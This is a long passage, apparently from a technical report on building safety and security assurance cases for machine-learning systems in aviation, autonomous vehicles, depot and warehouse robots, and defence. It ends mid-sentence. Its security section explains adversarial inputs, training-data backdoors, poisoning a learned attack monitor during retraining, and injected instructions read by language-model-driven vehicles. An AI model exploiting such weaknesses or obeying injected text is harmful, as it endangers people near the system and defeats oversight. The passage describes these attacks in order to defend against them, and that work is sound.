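A network of TaxiNet's size, with two million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each, has 2^64,000,000 possible versions. With a million training images, the bound is 4.7, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For a network with 4,800 adjustable numbers and 100 million training examples, the bound is 0.023. Researchers have tighter bounds, but the comparison shows why small networks with plentiful data are easier to make a case for. Neither bound holds if the data come from the wrong conditions.

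Stability means that small changes have small effects. A model f is stable if a change to the input x smaller than some δ never changes the output by more than some ε:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

A stability requirement for the taxiing network might be that brightening an image by 1% changes the estimated distance from the centre line by at most 10 centimetres. The collision-avoidance network was not stable, because a change of 0.02 in its inputs switched its output from a hard left turn to a right turn. The training process should be stable too, so that removing a few images and retraining produces a model that behaves almost the same. A stable model isn't necessarily correct, since a network that always reports that the aircraft is on the centre line is also stable.

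Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably in adverse or unusual conditions, such as rain on the lens or a failing sensor. Many writers also count stability under small changes as robustness. Hawkins and colleagues use the word for performance on inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it. Inputs that an attacker has altered raise further problems.

#### Process or product

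The FAA is concerned that ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises how developers build a model over how the deployed model behaves. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects applicants to set requirements for the model itself and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The requirements should cover:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain;
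- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much its outputs change when its inputs change;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The FAA's concern is reasonable, because a team can follow a careful process and still produce a poor network. But testing can provide only limited evidence that a finished model meets a very strict target, so developers need evidence about the process too. Covering all valid inputs is also much more practical for some networks than for others. A computer can check all 160,000 combinations of four numerical inputs divided into 20 steps each, but no such grid is possible for camera images.

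### Where the aviation rules stand

European rules for AI in aviation are still at the proposal stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) or cooperates with them under human oversight (Level 2), but not advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). The public could comment until March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

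The proposal sets out a general framework, and a second is meant to apply it to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. A draft of EASA's technical guidance, released in June 2026, adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge.

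ED-324/ARP6983 is also late. The joint committee behind it has existed since 2019 and released a draft for open consultation in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the committee next meets on 7 December. Supporting documents, including ones on use cases and reinforcement learning, are due by mid-2027.

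The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard in time to support its rules. Without it, EASA can handle individual applications through special conditions based on its draft guidance. The FAA has deliberately started with individual projects and plans to base general guidance on them. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry that manufacturers will have to certify the same system twice if the two regulators do not agree on a common process, and that the cost could make some uses of machine learning uneconomic.

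### What is feasible now

The first edition of ED-324/ARP6983 will cover only components at assurance levels C and D, where failures have less serious consequences. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. At first, EASA will likewise accept only applications that have no learned components at levels A and B, and only if the developers used offline supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the restriction to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

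Collins has worked through a simple case with the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA approved a paper recording the agreement. The function is at level D, and the FAA did not relax that level's requirements for the network.

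This network is easier to assure than a pedestrian detector because a wrong suggestion has minor consequences and a pilot can reject it. The original algorithm can also supply as many correct answers as the developers need for training and testing, so nobody has to label data by hand. A network that lands an airliner using camera images has none of these advantages. Its failure could be catastrophic, and its developers cannot list all the images it might receive. It would need level A, for which the committee has no agreed method. Cofer, who co-wrote the paper with Bezzecchi, had already reached a similar view of perception networks after the taxiing project.

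EASA's restriction also limits what a guarded design can achieve. Developers cannot lower a network's assurance level merely because it is one part of a larger system. They must apply the full rigour of the level the safety assessment assigns to it.

### The gaps that remain

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, examines why arguments about autonomous AI systems fall short of those for conventional critical systems. It considers what causes uncertainty in the arguments and how to reduce it. In the earlier *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Benjamin Herd relate that uncertainty to the complexity of the model and the task.

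Both kinds of complexity affect the pedestrian detector. The task is complex because nobody can list everything that people near a crossing might wear, carry or do, so the requirements and the data have gaps. The model is complex because engineers cannot tell from its parameters how it will respond to an image they haven't tested, so test results alone don't establish that the detector meets its requirements. More images of familiar crossings would do little to solve either problem.

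Burton and colleagues recommend causal models of the environment and the system. These models describe which conditions cause which others. They could support more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent, and could also guide verification.

Suppose a car's camera faces low sun during 5% of its driving time, and the car meets groups of schoolchildren at crossings during 4%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.2% of the time, and a team might neglect the combination. But both depend on the time of day, and on winter mornings the sun is low when children walk to school. If the camera faces low sun for 40% of the time that groups are crossing, the two coincide 1.6% of the time, eight times as often. An engineer who had drawn the causal links would know to write a requirement for this combination and to collect images of it.

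A causal model can itself be incomplete, because an engineer who has never thought of low sun will leave it out. Burton and colleagues claim only that their proposed extensions to conventional methods, used together, may go some way towards reducing the gaps. They expect some uncertainty to remain because the environment and the system are inherently complex, so they consider it essential to work reflectively and iteratively and to make clear how strong or weak each safety claim is. In the pedestrian detector's assurance case, engineers might claim an accuracy of 0.93 at marked crossings in daylight, where they have thousands of independent images, and a much lower accuracy at unlit crossings in the rain. The designers could then keep the car off unlit roads in wet weather, or make it approach those crossings slowly enough to stop for someone it detects late.

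## Adding security to the safety argument

An accuracy of 0.93 at marked crossings measures how well a pedestrian detector works with the people, clothes and light found in ordinary driving. An attacker who finds an image that the detector misreads can hold it up at a crossing and make the detector fail there, however good its average is. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) summed this up as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". *Security-informed safety* (2023), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), likewise calls a safety case incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores the impact of security.

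### Chosen inputs and expiring evidence

Suppose the depot robot's camera network passes 3,000 independent trials without an error, which supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 on ordinary images. Each image has a million pixels, and an attacker can slightly lighten each pixel, slightly darken it or leave it alone, so one photograph has 3^1,000,000 variants. Even if the network misreads only one variant in a billion, that is more than 10^477,000 variants. Random tests would hardly ever hit one, but an attacker searches for them. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recent search methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to a model and no knowledge of its inner workings.

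Redundancy also protects less well against an attacker than against ordinary failures. Two perception networks may fail together only once in a million ordinary demands, but an input crafted to fool one model often fools another, and several studies have found that different models learn similar decision boundaries. If half of the inputs crafted to fool the first network also fool the second, an attack using those inputs defeats the pair half the time.

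A clean operating record is weaker evidence too, because the chance of failure can jump when somebody decides to attack. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, point out that often nobody has attacked a system because they lacked the motive rather than the means. For example, a robot can run for three years without trouble and then face its first attack in the week it starts carrying something worth stealing.

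A security claim has to describe an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they can control, such as the training data or the inputs, and by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, while a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. Engineers can't test the claim that a robot is secure, but they can test the claim that it stays inside the fence even if a visitor to the yard puts up misleading pictures.

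Evidence can also become outdated even if the robot doesn't change. Vassilev and colleagues report that two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that another group bypassed 13 published defences. Each defence had presumably passed its makers' own tests. A report that a network resists known attacks should therefore be dated and list those attacks, and the case should identify who watches for new ones. The strongest tests come from people who know the defence and design an attack against it.

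Mathematical proofs last longer but cover less. In randomised smoothing, software adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the network's most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows a change of 0.003 to every colour value at once, which nobody would notice. But changing just two pixels by half the brightness range in all three colours already comes to 1.22. The proof rules out invisible tampering across the whole image and does nothing about a sticker.

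### Which claims the threats undercut

| Threat | Claim it undercuts | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | The model meets its requirements on the inputs it will receive | Tests by skilled attackers, proofs for small changes, a guard that uses a different kind of sensor |
| Poisoned training data | The data are accurate and suit the task | Records of where each item came from and who could change it, searches for suspicious items |
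| A compromised model or supplier | The installed model is the one the team verified, and has no hidden behaviour | Digital signatures, the supplier's own security case, independent tests |
| Injected instructions | The system acts only on instructions from people entitled to give them | Tests with hostile text, limits on the system's actions that the model cannot lift |

Attackers in the field often use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. About 100 were attempts to fool the detector, and these used cropping, masking and blurring rather than sophisticated optimisation. A test plan that covers only the attacks in research papers could miss these simpler methods.

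Poisoning that makes a network worse at everything usually lowers its measured accuracy, but a backdoor makes the network misbehave only when a particular mark appears. Verification images without the mark give normal results, so keeping those images from the developers doesn't protect against a backdoor. Attackers can also target monitors. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes. An attacker who imitates faulty sensor signals during retraining can teach the detector to accept a real attack later. If a safety case relies on a learned monitor, the monitor's training data need the same protection as the main network's.

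A digital signature proves that nobody has altered a model since the supplier signed it, but the supplier may have signed a compromised model. So the buyer also needs evidence about the supplier's own work, which the supplier may want to keep secret. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) suggests treating the confidential part as a black box that comes with a description of its quality. The buyer then has to trust that description or appoint somebody who is allowed to inspect the confidential part.

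Injected instructions are mainly a danger for systems that contain language models. Developers let these models read web pages and documents and use software tools, so text in a document can act as a command. The vision-language-action models that drive cars could have the same weakness. An argument that such a car rejects dangerous requests from its passengers doesn't cover instructions painted on the van in front. One safeguard is a limit enforced outside the model, such as a rear sensor that blocks reversing whenever it detects an obstacle, no matter who the instruction appears to come from.

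Conventional cyberattacks also remain possible. Guidance from the University of York notes that an attacker could crash an autonomous vehicle by sending false data to the planner that sets its target speed, even though that planner contains no machine learning.

### Building a security case

A security assurance case has the same parts as a safety case, but its top claim is that something is acceptably secure. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, requires one. Mohamad's method for building them, CASCADE, starts from assets, the things worth protecting. For the depot robot's original cut-off, with its satellite receiver and stored map, one branch might run as follows:

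1. Asset: the stored map of the fence.
2. Security goal: only the maintenance team can change the map. CASCADE considers confidentiality, integrity and availability for each asset, and this goal concerns integrity.
3. Threat scenario: somebody installs a map that shows the fence further out than it is.
4. Attack paths: the depot's update server, or a laptop plugged into the robot.
5. Risk treatment: the makers can accept the risk, reduce it or transfer it to somebody else. They reduce it by making the device reject any map without the team's digital signature.
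6. Evidence: a log of 500 altered or unsigned maps that the device rejected, and access records for the signing key.

The claims in the middle of the argument state that particular attacks cannot happen, for example that nobody can install a false map through the update server. Company-wide rules, such as how staff handle keys, go into a generic sub-case that the company can reuse for other products.

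CASCADE adds two kinds of claim about the case itself. A completeness claim is that a list leaves nothing out. If the list of assets contains only the map, this claim is false, because the cut-off also relies on satellite signals, which somebody could fake. The survey of the yard doesn't cover this attack, because nobody was faking signals that day. A confidence claim is that the evidence is strong enough. If the testers altered all 500 maps in the same way, the log is much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

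Mohamad developed the method with a cybersecurity expert at Volvo Trucks, who found that an example case for a headlamp fitted the company's practices. A study at a large medical-device maker identified 17 uses for such cases, though the company would have needed a new role and extra steps in its design reviews. These results show that engineers can fit the method into their work, but neither study measured whether the products became harder to attack.

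The wider literature has the same gap. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020) reviewed 51 papers, selected from 8,440 search results across three databases, and found 26 approaches to building a security case. Sixteen covered the whole case, six only the argument and four only the evidence. Five of the sixteen gave no example of evidence. Only 12 of the 51 papers had an author from industry. For most of the example cases, the researchers who had proposed the method also built the case and judged the result.

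Companies also struggle with evidence. Mohamad held group discussions with practitioners at six companies and found that individual teams mostly produced security evidence for themselves, without a company-wide system. The difficulties were more organisational than technical.

### The robot that passes both reviews

Security and safety specialists can do their work properly and still miss a danger. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Pentagon assurance process, illustrates this with a hypothetical robot. Penetration testers, who try to break into a system with its owner's permission, look for familiar software weaknesses. A safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable enough. Neither group examines what happens if somebody crafts an input that misleads the AI.

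To illustrate with invented details, suppose the robot moves pallets in a military warehouse and uses a neural network to detect people in camera images. The testers spend two weeks trying to log in, tamper with updates and take over the radio link, and fail. The board sees that the brakes worked in 99,999 of 100,000 stops and that the network found the person in 999 of 1,000 ordinary images. Both groups approve the robot. Then somebody sticks a printed pattern on a pallet, the network fails to detect a worker standing beside it, and the robot drives at the worker.

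Both reports are still accurate. Nobody broke into the software, and the brakes would have worked if the robot had used them. But neither report claims that the robot avoids people even when somebody has deliberately altered what its camera sees. The safety board would regard that as an attack, and the testers as a question about driving. Kapusta and colleagues add that the two professions use different words and measures. Safety engineers discuss hazards and mishaps, while security specialists discuss threats and exploits.

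Once the claim is in the case, the designers can see that more penetration tests of the same kind won't support it. They could commission tests with crafted patterns, or add a laser scanner that stops the robot for any object in its path. The scanner would support the claim better, because a pattern that fools an image classifier doesn't change the distance the scanner measures to a worker's legs. The case would then need evidence that nobody can easily blind or disconnect the scanner.

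### Three ways to join the cases

A project can merge its safety and security arguments into one case. Under the hazard "the robot hits a worker", the case then lists both worn brakes and deliberate deception of the camera as possible causes, and one group of reviewers sees both. Kapusta and colleagues favour this kind of integration, partly because separate reviews force developers to repeat tests and write slightly different reports for each office.

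Johnson and Kelly consider fully unifying safety and security analysis unrealistic for complex projects. Joint methods often need safety and security specialists in the same room for days, and security teams tend to be small and short of skilled people. A single risk score hides important differences, because safety engineers usually rate a hazard by severity and likelihood, while the likelihood of an attack is hard to estimate. It's also unclear how a team could add a new threat to a merged analysis without re-evaluating the whole system.

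One proposal is to keep two cases, one for safety and one for security, with synchronisation points at which the teams exchange agreed information. Each team keeps its own methods. For the warehouse robot, the safety team would give the security team a list of the inputs that could cause a collision if they were wrong, with the camera image at the top. The security team would reply that anyone in the warehouse can change what is in the camera's view. The safety team would then add the laser scanner, and the security team would add the scanner to its list of assets. The exchanges could fail if they became a formality or happened after the design was fixed.

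*Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), builds on Johnson and Kelly's framework. It notes that many standards require safety and security teams to interact, but there was little advice on how to structure the joint argument. According to the SCSC page *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, the group was still working in 2025 on how to evaluate and trade off safety and security risks.

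The simplest arrangement is a safety case that lists security claims as assumptions. The depot robot's case already assumes that the stored map shows the fence in its true position. That assumption could refer to the security claim that only the maintenance team can change the map. This keeps the safety case short and the security details confidential. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has published a guide to the assumptions behind combined safety and security measures, some with measurable indicators. For the map, an indicator could be the number of updates rejected each week.

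Writing an assumption down can be enough to show that it is wrong. For example, "Nobody can alter what the camera sees" is plainly false in a busy warehouse. But in this arrangement the safety engineers state what they need from security, and nothing prompts anyone to check whether a security measure creates a new hazard. The arrangement suits a simple device with a few well-defined inputs, such as the cut-off. A system that takes in pictures or text from untrusted people needs at least two linked cases, because the security team will keep finding new ways to mislead the system.

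### When safety and security conflict

Software patches are a common source of conflict between safety and security. Johnson and Kelly observe that several major security patches can appear before a team can finish one full analysis. Suppose that patches for the depot robot's radio software arrive every three weeks and that re-verifying the robot takes six. The depot will always be running software with known weaknesses if it waits for verification, or software that nobody has fully verified if it installs each patch at once.

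Giving the cut-off its own computer and no radio can ease this conflict, because a patch to the steering computer then leaves the cut-off's code and braking evidence unchanged. The engineers mainly have to recheck that the steering computer cannot restore power to the motor, which might take a day. They can then patch the robot the same week and finish the remaining tests later.

Restricting access to keys can also delay a rescue. One claim in the case is that only a person with a key can restore power after a stop, and security staff want few keys in circulation. But if the robot has stopped on somebody's leg, rescuers can't wait for the manager to bring one. The designers could fit a lever that releases the brakes while the motor stays off, so that anyone can push the robot away. The robot might then roll on a slope, so the brakes have to engage again as soon as the rescuer lets go. The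 lever also makes the robot easier to steal, but the depot may well accept that risk.

Even shutting a system down can be dangerous. Dstl's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) gives the example of an attack on railway signalling services. Switching off the affected service may limit the intrusion, but it also deprives signallers and train drivers of information they need for safety. The York guidance describes a similar problem, in which an attacker who can trigger a vehicle's emergency brake could stop it in the middle of a junction. A guard designed to brake under any uncertainty would make this attack easy.

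Reviewers need the assurance case to explain clearly how the system stays safe, but Johnson and Kelly warn that the same explanation shows attackers the system's weaknesses. A company can publish the main argument and restrict access to the detailed evidence, as long as an independent reviewer sees both.

When safety and security conflict, the assurance case should state the decision as a claim. For the patch, the claim could be that running the patched steering software for up to six weeks before full re-verification is safer than running the old version. The evidence would be a description of the weakness, the check on the power connection and a short driving test. The case should also record the rejected alternatives, such as parking all the robots, the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk, and any open defeaters, such as the possibility that the patch slows the steering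 computer under heavy load. After six weeks the claim lapses, and somebody has to produce the full re-verification results or take the robots out of service.

### A recent trial

Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of their framework and say it needs more detail before people can apply it. Dstl described the closest recent test of joint analysis in November 2025. It hired a contractor to extend CAIRIS, an open-source tool for security requirements, to handle safety and human factors as well. The contractor then used the tool to write requirements for a phone plugin that tracks drone deliveries to military units. Dstl had listed in advance what a good specification should cover. The test did not involve a learned component.

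The contractor had a month but spent only about a week on the work. This produced 57 requirements, including 8 on security and 23 on safety and human factors. They covered 69% of Dstl's points about equipment, half of its points about training and none about military doctrine. Dstl thought that better time management, quality checks on the results and more access to defence experts could have improved coverage considerably. The trial had no comparison specification written without the tool, so it shows that joint analysis is workable but not that it finds more problems than separate analyses would.

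Some of the requirements were for the wrong system. One required the drone to detect counterfeit satellite signals, which matters for safe delivery but is outside the control of a phone plugin. Dstl recommends that teams pass such findings on to whoever is responsible for the other system, because they may otherwise be lost.

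## Building and updating the case over the system's life

The claim that the depot robot may run patched software for six weeks is useful only if somebody checks when the period ends and acts on it. In April 2025, Kapusta and colleagues from the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory proposed a process for planning this work before a system enters service.

### Prepare, establish, maintain

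The top-level claim for every system in this process is that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, it "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". A robot that never moved would be safe but would not satisfy this claim, because it would not achieve its intended outcomes.

| Phase | Inputs | Steps | Outputs | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | A need, a finished or proposed system, and its development documents | Start an assurance plan; describe the need, the system and its AI components; define the claims; decide what evidence they need and how reviewers will accept it; plan the upkeep | System documentation, claims, a strategy for supporting them | None of its own, but the team sets the rules for later approval |
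| Establish | The system, its development documents and the plan | Plan, carry out and analyse an assessment; make improvements and check them; submit the case for review | An assured system, an approved plan, the assurance cases | Stakeholders accept the case for the top-level claim |
| Maintain | The system in service and the plan | Monitor operation, gather feedback, control changes, reassess, respond to incidents | Continued assurance, or a return to an earlier phase | Repeated whenever the plan calls for it |

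In the first phase, before the team has any results, it decides what evidence it will need. This makes it harder to pick a pass mark that the system has already met, although the team can revise its decisions later.

The second phase is a loop that ends when the stakeholders accept the case. For the warehouse robot that failed to detect a worker beside a patterned pallet, one round could involve testing the robot with printed patterns, adding a laser scanner, and testing it again. Early rounds may only explore possible hazards, while later ones test the system in realistic conditions.

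That acceptance lasts only as long as the system stays within its scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks. Operators therefore reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever they find an unanticipated risk.

Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no limits on risk or performance, prescribe no methods for assessing either, and assign no roles, so that programmes can use existing standards. Two programmes could therefore follow every step and accept very different levels of risk. Developers also write the protocols by which stakeholders express their confidence, so a weak protocol could make it easy to accept a weak case. The proposed process is intended to supplement the department's existing rules for acquisition, safety and cybersecurity.

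### MITRE's process and the British rules

The proposal draws on the four-step process in *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), published for MITRE. Kapusta worked on both. MITRE's process is meant for any sector, while the proposal adds the approvals that military systems need. Both use an assurance plan. MITRE's plan includes a change protocol, which covers how to make a change safely and which changes to the system or its surroundings require the team to repeat the assurance process.

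MITRE tried the process on a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and records them. The two main hazards the team identified were recording the results under the wrong patient's name and getting lost. It redesigned the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely, independent failures, and added an indoor positioning system to check the robot's location. The team then repeated the process on the completed robot and identified 58 risks. Tests in simulation and with people indicated that the design controlled these risks adequately. The team also wrote a plan for reviewing and testing later changes but didn't put it into practice, so the pilot provides little evidence about upkeep.

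The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets rules for the ministry's staff from a system's pre-concept stage to its disposal. Rules that use the word "must" are compulsory, while "should" marks good practice. The directive covers object recognition for surveillance and language models for human resources, but not predictive text on phones or low-risk use of office assistants.

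JSP 936 has no scale of dependability either. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and the people responsible for the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. The directive is more specific about data, requiring teams to keep training, test and verification data separate, record where the data came from, and put all data that influence the AI's output under version control. The Ministry of Defence also lists monitoring performance throughout the system's life as a typical aim of planning. If an AI will keep learning in service, the plan should cover how the team will control and assure the changes.

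The ministry describes the directive as an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. A team that can't yet comply should understand the resulting risk and plan a route to compliance. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each organisation within the ministry has since nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook to support the directive, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The November 2024 version of the directive appears to be current, although the ministry promised a review at least every two years and one was due by November 2026. Pulse Augur lists a 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow on the practical challenges of applying the directive.

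### Attaching evidence to claims

Project Bluebird, a partnership of the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, provides an example of the second phase. It has built a digital twin of British airspace, a simulation that replays real flights and predicts where aircraft will go. Researchers use the twin to train and test AI agents that direct traffic. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe the assurance case they are building for it. The top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. They don't claim safety, because the twin controls no real aircraft.

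They divide the argument into four parts:

1. The data match the real world.
2. The simulated airspace matches the data.
3. The predicted flight paths match the replayed ones.
4. The twin gives AI agents accurate information and a fair test.

Each part relies on the one before. This division helps locate errors. If a replayed flight matches the data but the predicted path does not, the fault is in the predictor.

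Claim 5.1.1 is that the language model GPT-5 generates the traffic scenario a user requests. The evidence comes from benchmarks in which the researchers vary one setting at a time. In one, they vary the number of aircraft from 2 to 30, keep the duration, routes and intersections fixed, and average the results over ten artificial sectors. They require a score of 100% because a scenario that does not match the request is useless. GPT-5 reached 100% after receiving feedback on its errors, and came close without feedback. The claim still needs a test of whether rewording a request changes the result, as well as ratings by air traffic controllers.

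Claim 8.1.1 is that the range of descents the twin predicts for Boeing 737-800s resembles reality. The twin predicts a range because controllers don't know details such as an aircraft's weight. Keane and colleagues compare the predictions with real flights that they kept out of the training data. They report the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For airspeed in the upper part of the descent it is 0.159, so at some speed the share of simulated aircraft flying slower differs from the real share by about 16 percentage points. They also report the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which values must shift to turn one distribution into the other. It is 2.73 knots for the same airspeeds and 31.8 seconds for the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent.

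This evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores because it has no pass threshold. The researchers say a suitable threshold depends on the aircraft type and the amount of data, so for now they check whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions improve on old ones. A reviewer can't tell from these checks whether 31.8 seconds is good enough. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses about 1,060 feet in that time, and the usual vertical separation between aircraft is 1,000 feet. The figure compares whole distributions and isn't the error for any single flight, but it is large enough to need justification.

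Keane and colleagues do not yet consider the twin assured. They use the case to identify the evidence they still have to produce.

### What makes a case out of date

The twin's case also shows how evidence can become outdated. The researchers trained the flight predictor on data from July to September 2019. If airlines have since changed how they fly descents, the predictor's old test results no longer describe its performance, even if the software hasn't changed. Engineers call this drift. Worn brakes or a scratched camera lens can have the same effect. The planned use of live data makes the problem harder, because engineers must check the data as they arrive instead of once, as they can with historical data. The twin would need to warn its users when data are late or fall outside its operating domain.

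Retraining can fix drift but weakens the earlier evidence, and replacing a component weakens it more. Each language model has its own claim in the twin's case, so a successor to GPT-5 would start with no evidence. If releases are frequent, the evidence may never catch up with the current version. JSP 936 warns that in rapid development cycles, programmers may already be writing the next version while others are still testing the last.

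New operating conditions can invalidate a case even if the system hasn't changed. When the British ministry buys a civilian robot, it must identify how military use differs from the conditions the robot was designed for, and test the AI under the conditions that differ. An incident can reveal that a claim was false all along, or that the case omitted a hazard. If a parcel falls off the depot robot and hits somebody, the full safety case needs a new branch for that hazard, even though every claim about the fence may still be true.

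#### One update, claim by claim

Suppose the depot robot's camera network misjudges positions in autumn fog, and the team retrains it on foggy images. The new network is more accurate but slower, producing five readings a second instead of ten.

| Claim | Effect of the update | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| The position is within 0.5 metres of the truth at least 999 times in 1,000 | Reopened | 3,000 new independent trials without an error, using images the developers haven't seen |
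| The monitors detect any larger error within 0.25 seconds | Reopened | New detection tests and alarm thresholds |
| After an alarm, the robot stops as it does at the 2-metre limit | Unchanged | None, because the brakes, load and speed are the same |
| The robot stops in time even if a reading goes wrong just before the limit | Reopened | A new calculation |
| The installed network is the one the team verified | Reopened | A new digital signature and records of where the foggy images came from |
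| Only a person with a key can restore power | Unchanged | None, if the update didn't touch the wiring or power controls |

Suppose the behaviour monitor waits for the next reading and then takes 0.15 seconds to compare it with the last. This takes at most 0.25 seconds with ten readings a second, but up to 0.35 seconds with five. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers 0.525 metres in 0.35 seconds. The original design had only 0.4 metres to spare, so the robot could end up 12.5 centimetres beyond the fence.

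The monitor's settings are also wrong. The robot can now move 0.3 metres between readings, so two acceptable readings can differ by as much as 1.3 metres. The old limit of 1.15 metres would therefore cause needless stops. The team could raise that limit and make the device cut power 2.2 metres from the fence. But the robot might then be unable to reach a loading door near the fence, which would undermine the claim that it does its job.

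This update would have passed a test of accuracy alone. The team finds the problem only if the case records that the stopping calculation depends on ten readings a second.

### Cases that change during operation

Some changes happen too quickly for people to rewrite the argument. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases (more broadly, dynamic assurance cases), which use operating data to update confidence in their claims. Asaadi, Denney, Pai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of update. People revise the written argument between missions, because its main purpose is to convince other people. During a mission, software calculates a number that the system can act on.

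A group at NASA's research park in California developed assurance measures for the taxiing aircraft described earlier. An assurance measure is the probability that a stated property holds, in this case that the aircraft is less than 2 metres from the centre line.

The researchers built a statistical model, a dynamic Bayesian network, that divides the runway's width into nine strips. At each step, the model calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each strip from the previous position, the neural network's previous estimates (which determined the steering), the current image, and a check for unfamiliar images. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven strips within 2 metres of the line. The model also predicts six steps ahead, with each step lasting a third of a second. In one simulated run, it calculated a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was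 within the limit.

The claim fails when the model estimates at least a 30% chance that the aircraft is 2 metres or more from the line. Engineers chose this threshold by judgement, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against needless stops. It is lenient, but crossing the 2-metre limit doesn't put the aircraft off the runway.

The researchers compared the measure with the neural network's own estimates in simulated conditions that neither had met in development:

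| Network's training images | Test conditions | Deviations detected by the network | Deviations detected by the measure | False alarms from the network | False alarms from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
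| Included clear mornings | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |
| Included clear mornings | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of acceptable positions that the network or the measure wrongly rejected. The improvement is greatest under cloud at 12:15, but the measure rejected one in five acceptable positions there, which could mean many unnecessary stops. The perfect scores are hard to interpret without the number of deviations tested. By the rule of three, 100 detections out of 100 would still allow a miss rate of about 3%. The researchers left the reliability of the measure's own software for later work.

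Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) had earlier tried a simpler measure for the neural network alone in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, a study first presented in 2019. They trained a second model to predict the network's error on each image and the uncertainty of that prediction. In conditions like those in its training data, 68% of the real errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two, close to the 68% and 95% expected from a normal distribution. The uncertainty rose in fog and at six in the evening, as it should. But it also rose during the first 350 or so images of one run in familiar conditions, where some of the real errors were more than two standard deviations from the prediction. The researchers suspected that they had taken too few samples in those conditions.

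### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 0.9 can rest on ten observations or ten thousand. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, keep these situations apart by giving each claim three numbers. Belief, b, is the weight of evidence for the claim. Disbelief, d, is the weight against it, and uncertainty, u, is the weight not yet committed either way. After r observations in favour and s against, let N be the total r + s + W. Then

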